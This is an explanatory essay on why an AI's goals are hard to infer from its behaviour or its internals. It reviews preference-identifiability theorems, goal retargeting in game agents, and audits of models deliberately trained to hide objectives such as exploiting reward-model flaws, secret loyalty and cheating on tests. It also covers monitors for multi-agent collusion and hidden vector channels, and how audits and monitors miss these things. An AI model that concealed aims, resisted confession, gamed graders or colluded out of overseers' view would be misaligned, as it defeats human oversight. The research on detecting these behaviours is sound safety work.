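Engineers who doubt a trained model's goals can at least run it many times and watch what it does. But behaviour depends on both an agent's goal and how the agent pursues it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Research on inferring what people want shows that this is a serious problem.

### One policy, many possible goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give their observer every advantage. It already knows how the world works and has a person's complete policy π, which covers what she would do in every situation. It only has to split the policy into a reward R, which scores what she cares about, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy. "Planner" here covers all her reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. A pair explains the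 policy if

p(R) = π

A theorem shows that for any policy π and any reward, some planner returns π when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always returns π.

Suppose a booking worker sees one hotel at a time, either quiet or noisy, and can book it or keep looking. It books quiet hotels and passes over noisy ones. The natural explanation is that it wants a quiet hotel and acts sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function that can explain any policy. The table shows the rewards in each pair for the worker's policy.

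| Planner | Book quiet | Pass over quiet | Book noisy | Pass over noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The indifferent planner returns the same policy whatever the reward, so the worker might want nothing. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the worker earns a point for each action it actually takes. The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so the worker always does what it likes least. The behaviour also fits the natural explanation with both halves reversed, in which the worker wants noise and consistently acts against its own wishes.

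Most work on inferring rewards, known as inverse reinforcement learning, avoids this by assuming a particular planner. Some ambiguity remains even then. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then fixes the reward only up to a change of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where β is the discount, s′ is the next state and Φ gives each state any number. For example, a bonus for opening a hotel's web page makes no difference if the worker loses it again on leaving. This kind of ambiguity doesn't change which policy is best in the world under study, but a wrong guess about the planner can reverse the goal.

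A helper that doesn't know the reward can't rule out a large loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that, whatever the helper does, under some reward its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose it has to pick one of two hotels without knowing which is worth 1 to the traveller and which is worth −1. Picking the wrong one means a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other method guarantees a smaller one.

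### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K_L, the length of the shortest program that produces something in a computer language L. Take any pair that explains the policy, including the simplest one. A short instruction applies its planner to its reward and produces π, and another turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. Therefore

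K_L(degenerate pair) ≤ K_L(any compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the extra instructions. If the natural explanation takes 10,000 bits and c is 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 10,100 bits and may take far fewer. The reversed explanation also costs little extra, since it only adds two minus signs.

The argument depends on the language used to write the explanations. One could invent a language in which the natural explanation is a single 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as finding the action with the highest reward are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but choosing one because it favours the natural explanation would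 assume the conclusion.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The indifferent planner still does well if running time counts, because it doesn't use the reward. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because in each degenerate pair either the planner or the reward is trivial.

The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the natural explanation of a person's behaviour is much more complex, because it has to specify which of her habits are biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

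This part is open to objection, because an explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, just as the true laws of physics may be long. The conjecture also rests on human psychology, so it has little bearing on a booking worker. But the inequality and the problem of the reversed explanation apply to any policy. If a language has equally short commands for finding the largest and the smallest number, there is little reason to prefer the explanation that a worker maximises quiet to the explanation that it tries and fails to maximise noise.

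### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* defines the term more broadly, as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs. Examples include a probability for each pair, the assumption that the agent is fully rational, or information about the agent's code.

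In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player named Alice has a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which goal she has, but only to an observer who already assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

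*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls theories "prediction-identical" if no data will ever distinguish them. An engineer can use either of two prediction-identical theories of gravity. But a friend who wants to help Alice has to know whether she would rather win or lose, even if both theories of her preferences predict the same behaviour.

### When the tester chooses the goal

Someone testing an executor in a wrapper has an advantage over this observer, because the tester can write the goal g, watch what the executor does, and then write a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann don't analyse this case, so the argument that follows is an inference from their definitions and not a published result.

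Suppose one note asks for a quiet hotel and the next for a noisy one in the middle of the nightlife. A worker that follows its notes reverses its choices. An indifferent worker, which ignores them, makes the same choices both times, and an anti-greedy one, which works against them, gets both wrong. In this small world, two notes are enough to rule out the last two kinds of worker. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends a similar method for inferring rewards in general, collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known and learning from it how behaviour and reward are related.

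But the theorem applies again if the note is treated as part of the situation. There are then four situations, because each of the two notes can appear with either kind of hotel. A greedy planner that earns a point for each of the four observed choices would make all of them. A worker that cares only about its grader's approval might also make these choices. The contrastive-belief study of o3 tested this possibility by changing what copies of the model believed about their grader.

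The tester's problem also differs from the one in the theorem. A friend needs to know what Alice wants to help her, but nobody has to satisfy the booking worker's wishes. If the tester had the worker's complete policy, she would know everything it could do, and its motives wouldn't matter. In practice she has only a sample of its behaviour, and needs to know its motives to predict the rest.

A private preference that favours no action over another in the tests can't affect the results. A small one, like the worker's preference for a hotel chain, may also go unnoticed until the stakes are larger. Varying the goal g therefore rules out a worker that ignores its goal, but not one with a private preference that matters only in situations or under goals that nobody has tried.

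Random testing gives some assurance about ordinary use. If a tester runs 3,000 independent tests, drawn from the same mix of jobs the worker will later do, and finds no violations, the tester can be 95 percent confident that violations occur in fewer than about one job in a thousand. This estimate does not apply to jobs outside that mix.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that prediction can fail even when the observer knows the agent's goal. They imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how well treatments A and B work on ordinary patients. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a high level. Two models of the disease fit all the earlier observations. In one, A works for 20 percent of the new patients and B for 80 percent, while in the other, A works for 80 percent and B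 for 40 percent. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it relies on, so observers can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Past behaviour shows even less when the AI's aim is hidden. The AI's own estimate of B's advantage over A could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues calculate that past behaviour rules out anything below −0.4 if the AI's aim is the outcome that the doctors measure. If the AI instead has an aim of its own, by which at least 90 percent of the measured successes also count as successes, the limit falls to −0.64. Without any assumption about how the two aims are related, the limit falls to −1, so past behaviour rules out nothing.

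### What a capable agent's choices reveal about its world

An agent's beliefs are easier to recover from its behaviour than its goals are. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone determine an accurate model of how its world works.

The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time, and there are at least two actions. The agent always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. However the agent was designed or trained, it must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

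The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the tester wants to find out how likely a hotel is to accept a booking request. She tells the worker to either press button A and then get at most r acceptances from ten requests, or press button B and then get more than r. If the true chance of acceptance is 70 percent, B is the better choice at r = 6, with about a 65 percent chance of meeting the goal. At r = 7, A is better, with about a 62 percent chance. A worker that plans perfectly therefore switches from B to A at r = 7 as she raises r. The tester can work out from the button presses alone that the chance of acceptance is between about 64 and 74 percent.

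In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ is the tester's estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an event has a probability of one half, the tester can use an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 to estimate that probability to within about 7.5 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at goals for the next step may reveal nothing. In their experiments, which used a random world with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average as long as the agents did well on most long goals.

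*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. After choosing a button, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, so it only needs to judge which outcome is more likely.

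The demand for competence at every goal is harder to meet. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal can't stay within any fixed δ below 1 as goals get longer. They instead certify single transitions on which the agent does well, such as picking up a key. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. However, the tester needs a good estimate of a transition's true probability before certifying it.

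### Why aims are harder to recover than beliefs

A goal, a model of the world and a policy are linked, so that any two of them help to determine the third. Planning uses the goal and the model to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and the model to infer the goal. Richens and colleagues infer the model from the policy and the goal, which the tester supplies. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about people. Behaviour alone doesn't determine someone's rewards, beliefs and patience together, but their beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is known, for example when a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

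To succeed, an agent must also make choices that fit the facts outside it. A worker that badly misjudges how often hotels accept requests will fail at some goals, whatever it wants. But a private aim can go unused in every test without causing a failure. For the same reason, the proof recovers the true probabilities, but not necessarily the worker's beliefs about them. To recover those beliefs, Richens and colleagues have to assume that the worker acts almost as well as possible according to its own model of the world.

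The method also assumes that the worker pursues the goal it is given. Suppose button A carries the logo of the worker's favourite hotel chain, and the worker values pressing it as much as an extra 40 percentage points in the chance of success. At r = 6, A now rates 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.75 against 0.65 for B, so the worker switches one step early. The tester would conclude that the worker believes the chance of acceptance is between about 55 and 64 percent. If she knows that the true figure is 70 percent, she can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the worker has a false belief or a private preference.

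She could find out by moving the logo to button B. A false belief would leave the switch at r = 6, while the preference would delay it to r = 8. But a tester would think of this test only if she already suspected that the logo mattered.

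## What looking inside the models could establish

An engineer who has the booking worker's weights can observe its behaviour and also record its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes between input and output. She may find signs in them of a preference that nobody thought to test for. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an observer who sees only the policy. Auditors who look inside a model may want to establish different things, some much harder to establish than others.

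### Four claims an auditor might want to make

From easier to harder, an auditor might claim that:

1. the network represents a goal at a known place
2. changing this representation redirects the behaviour to a new goal
3. nothing else in the network steers the behaviour
4. all of this holds for the whole stack, including whatever the models pass to each other

The usual evidence that a network represents a goal comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activations. Suppose a probe predicts with 95 percent accuracy whether the booking worker is looking for a quiet hotel. If the worker's note contains the word "quiet", a classifier given only the note will do just as well, and the probe may have found only a copy of the input. The auditor therefore needs to compare the probe with a baseline classifier that is given only the input. Even if the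 probe beats the baseline, that doesn't show that the worker uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe many kinds of information that earlier researchers found in activations, and urge care about what its presence shows.

To find out whether the worker uses the information, the auditor has to intervene. She replaces the activations that represent "quiet" with those that represent "central", leaves the note alone, and checks whether the hotel, the flights and the rest of the plan change to match. This tests whether the worker can be retargeted through its activations instead of the note.

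The claim that nothing else steers the behaviour is the hardest to support, because no number of successful edits can rule out a counterexample. If the edit redirects 999 bookings out of 1,000, the remaining one could be an isolated error, or it could be the first sign of a private preference that matters more when the stakes are higher. A preference that no recorded input triggers may leave no trace in the activations, although it is still in the weights. The auditor therefore needs either a complete account of what the network computes or a limit on what the unexplained part can do, including in unrecorded situations.

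For a stack of models, the auditor has to establish this for each model and then examine the routes between them. Two models can share a preference or coordinate through messages that look ordinary.

### Pointing a search at a new goal

If engineers could redirect an AI by changing a goal inside it, they could make the AI safe. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a trained AI has what Wentworth calls natural abstractions, internal concepts that match human ones, such as what a user intends. It also assumes that the AI contains a retargetable search, a general process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. The engineers would find the search and the concept they want, then set that concept as the search's goal.

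Wentworth thinks engineers would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, so that a misaligned AI doesn't emerge before they intervene. He also considers the strategy too fragile for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. It appeals to him because it would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training gives an AI a different goal from the one its developers were training for, although developers would still have to choose the right goal.

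Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, agreed that the strategy was a useful baseline but thought the assumption about search was probably false. He considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. He also pointed out that search is limited by computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans.

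In the trip system, suppose the booking worker drafts ten itineraries and picks the one that best fits its goal. If its drafting habits put the favourite hotel chain in nine of the ten, an engineer could successfully give the search a new goal, but this would change only the choice among drafts that still favour the chain. So retargeting removes the inner alignment problem only if nothing outside the search steers the worker's behaviour.

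Wentworth replied that the shortcuts in a good search needn't depend on one goal. A program looking for a way through a maze can ignore the walls at first and use the straight-line distance to its destination as a rough guide, whatever the destination is. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search relies on shortcuts that only help it win, and its table of solved endgames would be useless if the goal changed to keeping as many pawns as possible.

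Shah then asked whether Wentworth had in mind an AI that uses search as a tool or one that consists of a single search. Wentworth meant roughly the first, with a search that calls itself to solve subproblems. Engineers would change only the outermost call and leave the search free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that training could produce such a system and saw no strong reason why the strategy would fail on it. But he still expected real systems to rely more on habits fitted to their training.

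His other objection was that the strategy needs very good tools. Even crude evidence would help in a safety method called debate, where one AI could point out that its opponent's activations suggest the opponent is thinking about making pathogens. The same evidence would be of little use to an engineer who wants to retarget a search, because she needs to find both the concept and the search.

### Goals in trained game players

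*Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to retarget a small agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for a series of achievements. Its network has about 5 million weights and was trained for a billion steps. The game seemed likely to encourage long-term planning that engineers could direct at different goals.

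The first attempt used linear probes, which try to detect a property from a weighted sum of activations. They predicted with high accuracy which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. But baseline probes given only the agent's observations did just as well, because the surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible action obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations also failed to make the agent pursue other goals. This is evidence against a simple internal list of goals, though the network could still encode its goals in a form that linear probes can't detect.

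The second attempt changed the agent's weights directly. The experimenters trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one that counted only killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. They then took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 percent of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well under the new reward as the retrained copy. The method also worked for goals such as making torches and building bridges across water.

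This shows that a small part of the network can redirect behaviour, but the engineer has to train a copy for each goal first. *Searching for Goals* interprets the transplanted weights as strengthening the agent's existing reflexes for particular goals. The experiment found no common set of weights that could accept an arbitrary goal. It also measured only how well the agent did under the new reward, so it doesn't show whether the old goals still influenced it.

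Some trained networks contain a search. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Searching for Goals* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained by reward had learned to plan far ahead using bidirectional search, which works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal. Nobody had programmed this search or given the network a separate world model, so the result counts against the view that training won't produce searches. However, Sokoban offers no practical way to test whether the search would accept a different goal.

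Mini and colleagues (2023) got closer to finding an internal goal in an agent that solves mazes. They found an internal feature that was only imperfectly correlated with the true goal, and changing it altered where the agent went. The game studies support claims about representation and control in particular networks, but the researchers did not try to rule out other influences on the agent's behavior.

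### Audits for planted objectives

Auditors of language models usually want to know whether a model has a hidden objective, an aim that shapes its behaviour but differs from the one it was given or the one it states. To measure how well auditors can find hidden objectives, researchers plant one in a model and ask people or programs to find it without being told what it is.

In a 2025 auditing game at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, a common kind of learned grader, and to conceal this aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The game showed that fuller access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from seeing inside the model rather than from reading its training data.

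Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on documents describing about fifty flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that include unnecessary decimal places or end by recommending a film. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these flaws, leaving five out. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of tricks. This resembles the reward-seeking that the contrastive-belief study measured in o3, except that here the researchers trained the model to do it deliberately.

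Before the last stage of training, an automated questioner could get the model to admit its aim. The researchers then trained the model to resist such questions, after which it almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the secret. Two less direct methods also failed: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a third-person description of the assistant. In the original game's model, these methods had revealed relevant information in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples, respectively.

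However, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature inside the model that was active when the model exploited the flaws. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature also responded to unneeded decimals, film recommendations and the documents from the first stage of training. But in the original Llama model it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers recognised the feature's connection with the hidden aim because they knew what they had planted, and they ran no audit to test whether someone without that knowledge would recognise it.

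In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to one country's interests and opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, making 56 models in total. An automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

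The investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and it raised the rate to 58.0 percent without access to internals. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups with stronger training against confession. The hardest group had an average success rate of 22.2 percent across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat on that group by more than 2.1 points.

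Access to the models' internals made a large difference in some cases. In one group of models, ordinary chat revealed their opposition to AI regulation in only one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, because its features pointed the investigator to the topic of regulation. A tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14, though two tools without access to internals reached 15. No internal tool helped with a model that was unduly positive only with Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the users' messages revealed the behaviour in up to 15 runs.

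Finding relevant evidence wasn't always enough. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. Its features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and what an investigator does with it. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might narrow the gap.

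At these success rates, a clean audit proves little. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the booking worker has a hidden aim, and uses an audit that never raises a false alarm. If the audit would find such an aim 58 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. If it would find the aim only 22 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 8 percent. These figures hold only if the worker's aim is as easy to find as a planted one. AuditBench's behaviours came from brief, narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually.

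### Comparing internals with a model's own explanation

A tool may appear to read a model's internals when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these two sources of information. They trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each decision involved ten facts, such as a car's price and colour, and the rule depended on one to four of them. A third of the models were trained to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and a third were not trained to explain themselves.

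An automated auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the model's decisions on other inputs. In some tests, it also saw either the model's explanations or the output of one internal tool for the same ten cases. The table shows how many predictions were correct, including those made with relevance patching, the most successful internal tool. Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision by tracing the fact's influence through the network.

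| Information in addition to the ten decisions | No trained explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them worked best. When they misled the auditor or hadn't learned to explain themselves, relevance patching added about 4 or 5 points, and a simpler tool of the same kind added about 3. The other internal tools didn't reliably help. Even the best tool did only slightly better than a program that didn't look inside the models but knew the general form of the rules, which scored between 76.3 and 78.5 percent.

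Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal tool can help. If A is the best accuracy that an auditor could achieve without the tool and A′ is the best accuracy with it, then

A′ − A ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I measures the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the examples, the explanation and the new input. If I is 0.02 (in natural units), the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool adds nothing, however detailed its output looks.

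An analysis of the tools' scores suggests why most of the tools failed. Relevance patching gave high scores mainly to the facts that the rule used. Another tool, the logit lens, converts activations halfway through the network into predictions of the next word. Its scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the rule used it, so it had found how the network represented the task rather than how it decided. A tool could likewise find a clear representation of every hotel's brand in the booking worker without showing whether the brand affected the choice.

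The rules became hard to recover even in this simple setting. When a rule depended on four facts, every method predicted between about 57 and 61 percent of decisions correctly, not much better than always guessing the more common answer. The researchers also had a coding agent try 78 ways to improve the auditor over about 25 hours. The agent improved on the best existing tool by one or two percentage points and found no new source of information.

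### Putting activations into words

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so an auditor doesn't have to interpret lists of features. An Activation Oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and this was the kind of tool that did well on opposition to AI regulation in AuditBench. A Natural Language Autoencoder writes an explanation without waiting for a question. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes how it learns. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to turn the text back into the activation. If ĥ(z) is its attempt, the verbalizer's reward is

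r = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The reward reaches its maximum, zero, when the reconstruction is perfect. The researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries, and a penalty then keeps its writing close to that style.

This reward encourages informative texts but doesn't measure whether each statement is true. Suppose an activation encodes only that the booking worker is comparing hotels near the Gare de Lyon. The verbalizer might add that the traveller is on business. This addition won't lower the reward if the reconstructor ignores it, and it might even improve the reconstruction if business travellers often stay near that station. The researchers therefore score explanations separately for usefulness, confabulation (plausible but unsupported details) and writing quality.

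*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports confabulation and omissions as known problems with these tools. Possible causes include limited training examples and the describing model's bias toward what a text is likely to contain. One test is to give the description to a separate model that has no access to the activation or the original text, and see which questions it can answer. With a new method, a model of only 4 billion weights described larger models' activations better than existing tools matched to those models.

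If a description of an activation adds a false detail, an auditor could believe that the worker has a goal it doesn't have, though she could check this by experiment. An omission is more serious for someone who wants to show that nothing else steers the worker. If the description doesn't mention the hotel chain, a reader can't tell from it whether the activation lacks the preference or the description left it out.

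### Several agents at once

A stack can go wrong even if no single model looks suspicious, because its models may be coordinating. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for signs of coordination in the activations of several agents at once. In their training scenarios, four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half of the runs, two of them are told to secretly steer the vote and can first talk in private. The researchers trained a probe to tell colluding agents from honest ones by their activations, then combined the four agents' scores in five ways. One way was to take the highest score. Another was to subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. With scores of 2.0, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, this gives 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.7.

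They report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with collusion than to one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In one test, a blackjack player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The probes had not trained on this game, but the best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

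The best method varied between models and tasks, and the researchers know of no single method that is best when nobody knows which agents are colluding. Someone who has to choose a method in advance might therefore get worse results than these figures. The blackjack test had only 20 honest runs, too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate reliably.

On scenarios with a different structure, such as sabotaging a code review, the best method caught only 38 percent of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Suppose a company runs 100,000 groups of agents and 100 of them collude. A monitor with these rates would catch 38 and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 25 would be real. Rose and colleagues suggest combining evidence over several interactions, but they haven't yet tested this on a large scale.

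In all these tests, the colluding agents had instructions to collude, so a probe could have learned to recognise the effects of such an instruction. To check this, the researchers used another team's task, in which two agents judge each other's work. A bug prevents the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they approved the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, and put the coordination into words in only two of those. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the others scored 0.64 and 0.73. Some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, which would make them a poor test of a collusion detector. Even so, the near-perfect results for instructed collusion may not carry over to collusion that arises without instructions.

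### Messages made of vectors

The blackjack players sent each other words, but a latent channel like the one in Figure's Helix contains no text to read. Such channels are attractive because they are efficient. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites a system in which agents that exchanged vectors used 50 to 80 percent less text than comparable agents and ran three to seven times as fast.

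Their own study, from August 2026, tests a monitor for these channels in simulated auctions. Some bidders belong to a cartel that tries to keep prices low, and one member can send another a vector that encourages low bids. The monitor first checks whether the vector is unusual compared with ordinary messages, then whether it changed the receiver's bid, and finally uses a sparse autoencoder to look for unfamiliar features. It trains only on ordinary messages, so it doesn't need examples of collusion.

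The check on the bid compares the receiver's choice with its choice in a matched case where the wrapper blocked the vector or replaced it with an ordinary one. If p gives the probability of each bid with the suspect vector and q gives it without, the score is

max(0, E_q[bid] − E_p[bid]) + 5 · Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term measures how far the vector lowers the average bid, and the sum measures any change in the probabilities. Suppose the receiver would bid 100 or 120 credits with equal probability without the vector, but bids 100 credits nine times out of ten with it. The average falls from 110 to 102, the sum is about 0.37, and the score is about 9.8. This is close to a direct test of noninterference, because it changes one input and measures the effect on the output.

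The monitor reached an average AUROC of 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family and 0.854 when they came from different families. These figures include cases where the cartel communicated in text. In larger auctions with up to 100 bidders, where only latent collusion counted, the monitor scored between 0.917 and 1.000. The comparison with matched cases contributed most to the scores in those auctions and, on its own, perfectly separated collusive from non-collusive cases.

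The conditions favoured the monitor because the researchers planted one fixed code and told the receiver that a private message was coming. They didn't test agents that invent a channel themselves. Kaur and colleagues also assume that the operator can rerun a decision with a different vector, which requires access to the models. When they replaced the suspect messages and decisions with matched ordinary ones, low bids by the cartel fell by 47.3 percentage points. Instructing selected members to behave independently reduced low bids by only 2 points.

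This method would be harder to apply to a robot like Helix, because System 2's vector is supposed to change what System 1 does. The monitor would need some way to tell a harmful change from a legitimate command. In the auction, a vector isn't supposed to lower bids, so any such effect is suspicious. The researchers had also decided in advance that lower bids were harmful, but there is no such direction to check for a preference that nobody has thought of.

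### What present audits can rule out

These experiments use planted aims or small agents, but companies already have to judge whether their most capable models are safe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three threats that could lead to catastrophe, along with automated research and development and the production of chemical and biological weapons.

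An audit that finds nothing can be evidence against misalignment but can't rule it out. In *AuditBench*, the investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42 percent of runs even with the best tool. When nobody planted the aim, researchers have no known answer to check the audit against, so they can't measure a success rate in the same way.

A developer can instead argue that its models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument doesn't depend on knowing the models' goals, just as a spending limit works whatever the booking worker prefers. But it could fail for a more capable model, even if that model's goals were no worse. To keep calling the risk low, the developer would then need stronger outside limits or much better evidence about the model's goals.
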